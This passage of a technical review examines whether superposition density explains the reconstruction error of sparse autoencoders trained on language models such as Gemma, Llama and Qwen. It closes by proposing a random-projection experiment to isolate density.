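Most of the SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in two public collections have an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. This conclusion is plausible for SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, but for other models it is an extrapolation from three layers.

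Even the correct L0 for an SAE may not equal k, because L0 counts only features that have a latent. In the running example, 100 of a million features are active at once. If all features fired equally often, an SAE that had learned 32,768 of them perfectly would have about three active latents. If their frequencies followed Zipf's law, it would have about 75. The estimate of 200 to 250 could therefore be lower than k. It could also be higher than k if the SAE splits features into several latents that fire together.

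### The estimates depend on what they are trying to measure

All these methods estimate density from a learned dictionary. If the dictionary is wrong because the model is dense, the estimate will be wrong too.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso validated their score on features at right angles to each other, with more dimensions than features, so those tests involved no superposition. In a layer with superposition, even the true directions pick up interference from other features. With 200 active features of equal value in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the interference has a typical size of 0.29, against a signal of 1. On language models the score worked best at n = 16,000, close to the median of the 32,768 latents, where positive and negative interference roughly balance. This may make the score somewhat less sensitive to interference, but nobody has shown that the score is still lowest at the true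 k.

By the threshold formula of Li and colleagues, a one-step readout needs about 12,200 dimensions to perfectly identify 200 active features among just 32,768, if the features are 0 or 1 and their directions are random. Gemma has less than a fifth that many dimensions. If the estimate of k is right, the SAEs used to make it probably activated many wrong latents.

Deng and colleagues found the same difficulty in synthetic tests, even with a greedy search instead of the encoder. Their scores levelled off at about 40 active features in 256 dimensions, so a much denser layer would have looked only slightly denser. Such a measure can still rank layers, since a clearly higher score points to more active features, but it will understate the difference between them.

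F could be too high or too low. False detections raise it by spreading activity over more latents, while merging correlated features lowers it. F also can't exceed the number of latents, so an SAE with 32,768 latents would give an estimate of at most 32,768 for both a layer with 50,000 features and one with 500,000. Using the same SAE settings on both layers doesn't solve this, because the size of the error depends on each layer's density.

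### Overlaps in models of different widths

Researchers can measure overlaps without an SAE when the directions are part of the model's weights. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) did this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* for GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They used the language model head, the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for each next token. Its rows, one per token, give tens of thousands of directions in far fewer dimensions. After they scaled the rows to length one, the average squared overlap was roughly 1/d for every model width d.

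They wanted to explain why larger models have lower loss. In their version of the toy model, when all features are in superposition, the loss falls as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies. It is also roughly proportional to k, the average number of active features, so it follows k/d. In the real models, the part of the loss that depends on size fell as d^−0.91. Shi and colleagues caution that these measurements don't identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network.

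The 1/d result gives almost no information about the number of features. Random directions give the same average however many there are, and the counting argument behind the Welch bound shows that the average cannot be much lower when directions far outnumber dimensions. For 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the smallest possible average is only 1.5 percent below 1/d, and for five million the gap is even smaller. The measurement does show that token directions are spread over the available dimensions about as evenly as random ones.

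The average squared overlap also doesn't show whether features are clustered. If each of 50,000 directions had an overlap of 0.5 with 50 others, the average in 768 dimensions would rise by only about a fifth. But if ten of those 50 features were active together with value 1, they would add 5 to the feature's readout, compared with a signal of 1. In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, overlaps also depended on how often features occurred. Up to about d²/2 of the more frequent features had well-spread directions, and the rarer ones overlapped more.

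The rows of the head are probes rather than feature directions in the linear feature model's sense, because the model takes their inner products with the final activation. Garg and colleagues showed that a probe can point well away from its feature's direction. The measurement also doesn't cover the middle layers, where researchers usually train SAEs. Overlaps there have to come from a learned dictionary, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the average overlap in an SAE's dictionary changes with the SAE's L0.

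### How tightly the evidence constrains m, k and interference

A firm lower bound on m requires features that researchers can define without an SAE and show to be readable. The packing degree proposed by Shi and colleagues makes this precise. Choose a tolerance ε and a class of decoders, and find the largest set of features such that

- every feature in the set overlaps with at least one other, and
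- a single decoder from the class leaves at most a fraction ε of each feature's variance unexplained.

The packing degree is the size of this set divided by d. For an antipodal pair of sufficiently rare features, it is 2 with a ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear one for any ε below ½. It can't exceed m/d, so demonstrating a packing degree for any decoder gives a lower bound on features per dimension. (It is also 0 if all features are at right angles, so a low value doesn't mean that a layer has few features.)

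Token embeddings allow such a bound. GPT-2 Small embeds 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions. Before the model adds positional information, exactly one token is active in each vector, and a decoder can identify it perfectly by finding the matching embedding. If tokens are the features, the packing degree is about 65.

Deng and colleagues explained over 90 percent of the variance in GPT-2's embeddings with only eight directions per dimension. In their decomposition, the token "season" combines directions for television shows, seasons of the year and lengths of time. The same vectors can therefore be described as having 65 features per dimension with one active, or 8 per dimension with several active. Comparing two models' densities requires using the same kind of description for both.

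The middle layers have no comparable list of known features. The number of latents in an SAE can be higher than m, because the SAE may split features, or lower, because it may miss most of the rare ones. The number of nearly orthogonal directions isn't a useful upper bound on m, because it grows exponentially with d.

For k, the estimate of 200 to 250 comes without a known margin of error, and even a modest error matters a great deal. Donoho and Tanner's formula for typical codes gives the largest number of features with which basis pursuit could still recover the code:

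| Model and width | Assumed k | k/d | Largest m for basis pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 2,304 dimensions | 100 | 0.043 | 230 million |
| Gemma-2-2B, 2,304 dimensions | 200 | 0.087 | 730,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 2,304 dimensions | 250 | 0.109 | 230,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 2,048 dimensions | 200 | 0.098 | 340,000 |

These are calculations for random directions, not estimates of how many features the models have. If k is 100, basis pursuit could work for almost any plausible number of features in Gemma, but if k is 250, a few hundred thousand would be too many. Current evidence doesn't show whether these layers are within the limit.

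Typical interference is much less sensitive to k. In Gemma, the earlier estimate of √(k/d) rises only from 0.21 to 0.33 as k goes from 100 to 250. But that estimate assumes that feature directions are unrelated. If related features cluster in language models as words did in Prieto and colleagues' networks, interference could be several times larger on some inputs, and it could either corrupt a feature's readout or help to reconstruct the feature. Estimating its size would require weighting the overlap of each pair of features by how often the two fire together. For the middle layers, both quantities still have to come from a learned dictionary.

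## Do denser models reconstruct worse?

Nobody can plot reconstruction error against density for a set of language models without reliable values for m and k. But we can predict the plot's shape if density caused the error, and check whether the published errors fit that prediction.

### What density should do to the error

If researchers trained equally good SAEs on several models, the unexplained variance should rise with the number of active features per dimension and depend much less on the total number of features. For an encoder that selects the right features but reads each one separately, the earlier estimate of (k − 1)/d gives an unexplained variance of 2.4 percent for 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions and 4.9 percent for 200. If the one-step encoder is what limits reconstruction, per-input inference should help most on the densest models.

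The error should also worsen sharply once k/d passes the limit for sparse recovery, but this would be easy to miss. Basis pursuit reproduces the activation exactly on both sides of the limit, because its solutions must satisfy Ax = y, but the number of nonzero entries in the code rises from k below the limit to about d above it. The jump would therefore appear in the L0 needed to reach a given error, and variation in k between inputs would blur it.

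Using the same L0 for every model can produce higher reconstruction error in wider layers even when density is the same. Suppose two layers have 0.05 active features per dimension, one with 768 dimensions and the other with 4,096. The narrow layer has about 38 active features and the wide one about 205. If all active features have equal values, an SAE with an L0 of 32 leaves out 17 percent of the variance in the narrow layer and 84 percent in the wide one. A fair comparison has to increase L0 with layer width or measure the error at many values of L0.

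### The closest pair of models

No known study has trained matched SAEs on language models whose density was measured independently. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove bounds relating sparsity to loss, but only for toy autoencoders that learn their own feature directions. SynthSAEBench varied layer width, but used synthetic activations.

The closest thing to a matched pair comes from *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026), a study of how safety-related features interact with the language of a prompt. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained BatchTopK SAEs on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with the same target L0 of 64, the same 500 million tokens and the same mix of text. The table shows averages over all layers for held-out text from the training mix and for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last column estimates (k − 1)/d, using the measured L0 in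 place of the unknown k.

| Model and test text | Dimensions | Latents | L0 | Unexplained variance | (L0 − 1)/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, training mix | 4,096 | 32,768 | 68.9 | 22.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WikiText | 4,096 | 32,768 | 70.5 | 24.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, training mix | 3,584 | 114,688 | 64.6 | 13.2% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WikiText | 3,584 | 114,688 | 69.4 | 12.6% | 1.9% |

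The estimate is too small by a factor of 7 to 14 for the two models, and it ranks them in the wrong order. Interference among the selected features is therefore probably a minor part of the error. The estimate is too large for Vompa's SAE on Qwen3-4B, which left only 0.11 percent unexplained compared with the estimated 1.2 percent.

L0 is only a stand-in for k, and Llama could have many more active features than its SAE allows. If all active features had equal values and the SAE's only mistake was to leave some out, the scores on the training mix would imply about 89 active features in Llama and 74 in Qwen. Llama is also wider, so these counts come to 0.022 and 0.021 active features per dimension. Even the reading most favourable to the density hypothesis therefore gives the two models almost the same density.

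Qwen's SAE also has 3.5 times as many latents as Llama's, and the learning rates differ by a factor of two. Dictionary size alone could explain the gap only if the error fell by about a quarter with each doubling of the number of latents. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained SAEs of only one size per model, so we can't tell whether it does.

### A few tokens can decide the score

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* compares more models, using SAEs that other groups released. It covers Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, Pythia-160M and Llama-3-8B with SAEs from EleutherAI, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen-Scope. The explained share stayed above 0.7 at every layer of every model and above 0.8 at most layers. It was lowest for Llama-3-8B and for the second half of Qwen3-8B's layers. It hardly changed between WikiText and The Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

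The two models with the lowest scores are also the widest, at 4,096 dimensions. They could score low because they are denser, but it could equally be because their SAEs' L0 is too low for their width. Architecture, dictionary size and training data also vary between the collections. The two EleutherAI models come closest to a common recipe, but one is more than five times as wide as the other.

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* had to deal with massive activations before it could compare the scores. A few tokens, including the first in every passage, have activation vectors 10 to 100 times as long as any other token's. Because the score adds up squared errors, these tokens count 100 to 10,000 times as much as ordinary ones.

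Suppose one token in a thousand has an activation 100 times as long as the rest. These massive activations hold 91 percent of the total squared length. If an SAE leaves unexplained 20 percent of the squared length of ordinary activations and 1 percent of that of massive ones, its overall error is 2.7 percent. If it leaves half of the massive activations' squared length unexplained, its overall error is 47 percent, even though it reconstructs the other 999 tokens in every thousand equally well.

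The comparison therefore excludes every token whose squared length is more than 20 times the median for its layer. This removes less than 1 percent of tokens and changes the explained share by less than 0.03 for four of the models. Only Qwen3-8B changes more, because massive tokens had accounted for most of its error. Its scores in later layers stay low after the exclusion, so massive tokens do not explain them.

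Published results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much this matters. Delisle and Tan report 0.04 percent overall and 33 percent outside the dominant direction, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar report 13.2 percent for the instruction-tuned version. Upadhyaya and Sikdar can't have included a well-reconstructed direction with 99.9 percent of the variance, because their score would then have been above 99.9 percent. The SAEs also differ in other ways, but these three numbers for nearly the same model are much further apart than the numbers for different models in the table above.

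The score in the five-model comparison is also uncentred. It divides the squared error by the squared length of the activations without first subtracting their mean. An SAE can reproduce the mean with its decoder's bias, using no latents, so a model with a large mean gets a better score. Suppose the SAEs for two models both leave 30 percent of the variance around the mean unexplained. If the mean accounts for 20 percent of the squared length in one model and 60 percent in the other, the uncentred errors are 24 and 12 percent. The first model then appears twice as hard to reconstruct, although the two are equal by the usual measure.

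Reconstruction is also easier for tokens early in a passage, which is why Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used only tokens after position 200 in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. A model tested on short passages will look better than one tested on long ones.

### What the autoencoders leave out

If crowding causes the error, the part of the activation that an SAE misses should show signs of it. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes and found that the error followed a power law in the number of latents, plus a constant, which means that some error would remain however large the SAE became. They suspected that activations contain something with a denser structure than SAE features, such as Gaussian noise.

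Engels and colleagues computed the missing part, the error vector y − ŷ, for about 247,000 tokens and fitted a linear map that predicts it from the activation y. The part that the map predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. They tested Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma Scope's SAEs, the map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error vector's variance, and typically about half.

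That is more than we would expect if the SAE were only missing some of the features in a crowded layer. Suppose the missed features are independent of the learned ones and spread over the activation space in the same way. If they hold a fraction s of the variance, the best linear prediction of the error is s times the activation, and it explains only a fraction s of the error's variance. For an SAE with 20 percent unexplained variance, the prediction would explain 20 percent of the error's variance. It would also point in the same direction as the activation, whereas Engels and colleagues measured a cosine of around 0.5. So the linearly predictable error is concentrated in particular subspaces that the SAE largely ignores, which evenly spread interference would not produce.

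They also found that for SAEs with an L0 of about 60 on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the number of latents grew, while the linear error shrank towards a floor above zero. The part that shrank probably consists of features that the smaller SAEs had not learned. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly as the SAEs grew.

To test whether the encoder caused the error, they kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm related to orthogonal matching pursuit. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. This small improvement is roughly consistent with the interference estimate for these SAEs, which is (60 − 1)/3,584, or 1.6 percent of the variance. The nonlinear error also falls as L0 rises, although interference among the selected latents should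 increase with L0. It therefore seems unlikely that most of the nonlinear error is interference that a better encoder could remove.

Density may still worsen reconstruction, because crowding may already have distorted the dictionary during training. If the true k is well above 60, the SAE would also have too few active latents, whatever algorithm selects them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate a k of 200 to 250 for the smaller Gemma model. At that k, an L0 of 60 would leave out at least 70 percent of the active features.

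Engels and colleagues found other signs that the two kinds of error differ when they trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both kinds of error affected the model roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error isn't just harmless noise.

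### Dense latents

A subspace that an SAE largely fails to capture could contain dense features, which are active on a large share of inputs. Sharing a dimension helps only when features are rare, so dense features probably have their own dimensions. A linear probe can then recover them easily, but an SAE has to use part of its L0 on them for nearly every token. If 20 of its 64 active latents are always on, only 44 remain for all other features.

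*Deep Latents, Long Memory* reports that the 1,000 most frequently active latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B fired on 3 to 7 percent of tokens on average, so about 30 to 70 of them are active on a typical token. Many SAEs have an L0 in this range, so these common latents may account for much of a typical code.

In the running example, by contrast, all features are equally rare. A thousand directions can all be at right angles in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so they need no superposition. If the model's own features have such uneven frequencies, rare features may account for most of m and a few common ones for most of k, so m/d and k/d would describe mostly separate groups of features. However, SAE latents are not the model's features, and training favours common latents because they reduce the error on more tokens.

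At constant density, the error can also depend on how often each feature fires. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models an SAE that distributes its latents among features. In the simplest version, every feature is either present or absent and needs one latent, and the SAE learns the most frequent features first. If the i-th most common feature fires with probability proportional to i^−(1+α), the variance left unexplained by N latents falls as N^−α.

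With 32,768 latents and features of equal size, this leaves about 33 percent of the variance unexplained if α is 0.1 and 11 percent if α is 0.2, even when the average number of active features is the same. The model assumes that features are orthogonal, so interference does not contribute to this threefold difference. Having too few latents can therefore, alone, produce a larger gap than the one between Llama and Qwen.

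### Features with more than one dimension

The sparse model assumes that each feature has a single direction, but some features need more than one. Months, for example, form a ring in the activations of several language models. Michaud and colleagues call these features manifolds and show that they can take up a large share of an SAE's latents.

The number of latents a curved feature takes up depends mainly on how many of them the SAE allows to be active at once. For a feature that can lie anywhere on a circle, an SAE limited to one active, nonnegative latent needs 32 directions to keep the error below 10 percent of the circle's radius, and 315 to keep it below 1 percent. If two latents can be active at once, three directions are enough to reconstruct every point exactly.

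Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. For a feature of r dimensions and length t, with fewer than r active latents available, the number of directions needed for an error of ε is at least a constant times

(t/ε)^((r − s)/s),

where s is the number of latents that may be active. With a five-dimensional feature and one active latent, halving the error takes about 16 times as many directions.

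A penalty on the sum of the code's values can cause an SAE to learn extra directions even when it is allowed to activate enough latents to represent a feature. Suppose an SAE has r perpendicular latents for an r-dimensional feature. A penalty with coefficient λ shrinks each value by λ, which leaves an error of length λ√r. A new latent pointing along that error has an inner product of λ√r with it. This exceeds the penalty coefficient λ when r > 1, so adding the latent lowers the loss. The argument doesn't apply to TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

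Michaud and colleagues analyze the case where all features are manifolds whose error falls as n^−β with n latents. If β is larger than α, the total error still falls as N^−α and the number of features learned grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the SAE keeps adding latents to common manifolds instead of learning rarer features, and the error falls only as N^−β. In one simulation, where only the most frequent feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features.

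They don't know whether real SAEs are in this regime. In their experiments with ReLU SAEs, a circle could absorb dozens of latents and some other shapes absorbed thousands. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the error stopped falling early. If real features vary in strength this way, manifolds may not be a serious problem.

Results on language models are mixed as well. Dalili and Mahdavi replace single directions with small groups that can represent a whole subspace. On Mistral-7B, 8 groups in their model responded to month names, compared with 77 latents in an ordinary SAE. The top two groups supplied 67 percent of the groups' activity on those words, while the top 12 latents supplied 28 percent of the latents' activity. On GPT-2, groups represented families of concepts more cleanly but reconstructed the activations worse at the same budget. If multidimensional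 features caused much of the reconstruction error, we would expect groups to reduce it. The tests therefore support such features as a reason why SAEs split concepts, but not as an explanation for high reconstruction error.

### Narrower text

Another way to change the number of relevant features is to keep the model and restrict the text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using only medical questions and answers. Across a range of L0s, these SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs with the same number of latents.

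Medical text probably uses only part of what the model represents, so the more likely reason for the improvement is that the same number of latents covers a larger share of the features in use. Having fewer features may also make reconstruction easier, but the improvement is too large for that alone to explain it. Reducing the candidates from a million to 100,000, with 100 active, lowers the width that basis pursuit needs only from about 1,330 to 935 dimensions, and it doesn't change (k − 1)/d.

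There are also explanations that don't involve the number of features:

- The medical SAEs specialise in medical text, so a test on such text favours them over SAEs trained on everything.
- All examples follow a uniform format, which makes the activations more repetitive.
- Training used 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens in the dataset, which leaves little unseen text for testing.

Restricting the text could reduce k as well as m, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Using the method of Engels and colleagues, the medical study found that the narrower SAEs left less error that was linearly predictable, but more nonlinear error, than Gemma Scope. A smaller set of features thus seems to help an SAE learn features it would otherwise miss, but not to reduce the nonlinear error.

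### Good reconstruction without learned features

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that a model has learned sparse features. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs score about as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones.

The likely reason is that the input is already sparse. Each position in a text contains one token from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, and a random network passes on much of that information. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law, an SAE with one latent for each of the 16,384 most common tokens would reconstruct about 90 percent of token embeddings perfectly with a single active latent, even if the embeddings were random.

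If activations were Gaussian noise with equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions, a one-step encoder with 32,768 random directions and 64 active latents would explain only about 15 percent of the variance. Llama's 77.6 percent is far higher, so its activations clearly have structure, but that structure could come from the tokens, from a few high-variance directions or from learned features. A layer that retains more information about the current token may be easier to reconstruct at any density. The later layers of Qwen3-8B might score lower partly because they retain less of this information, though nobody has tested this.

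### A test that would isolate density

A better test would be to change the density of a single layer, which researchers can do without knowing m or k. Comparing more pairs of existing models wouldn't solve these problems, because models differ in too many ways at once.

Multiplying one layer's activations by a random matrix P with fewer rows than columns turns each activation y into a shorter vector Py. In the linear feature model, y = Ax, so Py = (PA)x. The features and their values stay the same but share fewer dimensions. Halving the number of dimensions doubles both m/d and k/d. A random projection also roughly preserves lengths and angles, so related features stay clustered and massive activations stay massive.

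Researchers would train SAEs on the original activations and on projections of several widths, using the same tokens, the same number of latents and a wide range of L0s. At each width, they would compare three methods:

- an ordinary SAE,
- the SAE's dictionary with per-input inference in place of its encoder,
- a dictionary trained with per-input inference from the start.

The possible causes of error predict different results at a fixed L0:

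| Main source of the error | Halving the dimensions | Per-input inference | More latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference among selected features | error about doubles | removes most of it | little change |
| Active features beyond the SAE's L0 | little change | little change | little change |
| Features missing from the dictionary | little change | little change | error falls |
| Dense noise across the whole layer | error falls slightly | little change | little change |
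| Curved features | little change | little change | error falls slowly |

Noise is slightly easier to reconstruct in fewer dimensions because the same number of latents can match a larger share of it. In the second row, unlike the others, only a higher L0 helps. In practice several causes would act together, so the size of each change matters more than its direction.

The projections could also reveal a sharp limit. If Gemma-2-2B had 200 active features out of 100,000, basis pursuit should fail to recover typical codes below about 1,640 dimensions. Projecting the layer from 2,304 dimensions to 1,150 would cross that limit, and the L0 needed for a given error should rise steeply near it. If it doesn't, either the layer is already past the limit before projection, far fewer than 200 features are active, or the sparse model describes the layer badly.

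Researchers could test recovery as well as reconstruction by adding synthetic features with known directions and values to the real activations. They would keep the total variance of these features fixed while dividing it among 10, 50 or 200 active ones. Gaussian noise with the same covariance would be a control because it adds variance without adding sparse features. If the added features become harder to recover as their number rises, and the noise has no such effect, crowding is a problem in that layer.

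To score the models fairly, researchers would subtract the mean, use the same rule to exclude massive activations and the same range of token positions, and report the median error per token alongside the total. They would also repeat each run with several random seeds and include a copy of the model with random weights.

The same method would then apply to two models with different errors, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. If Llama is harder to reconstruct because it is denser, then projecting Qwen's activations to some smaller width should produce errors that match Llama's at every value of L0 relative to width. That width would show how much denser Llama would have to be, and researchers could check the ratio against separate estimates of k for the two models. If no width produces a match, density alone can't explain the difference.
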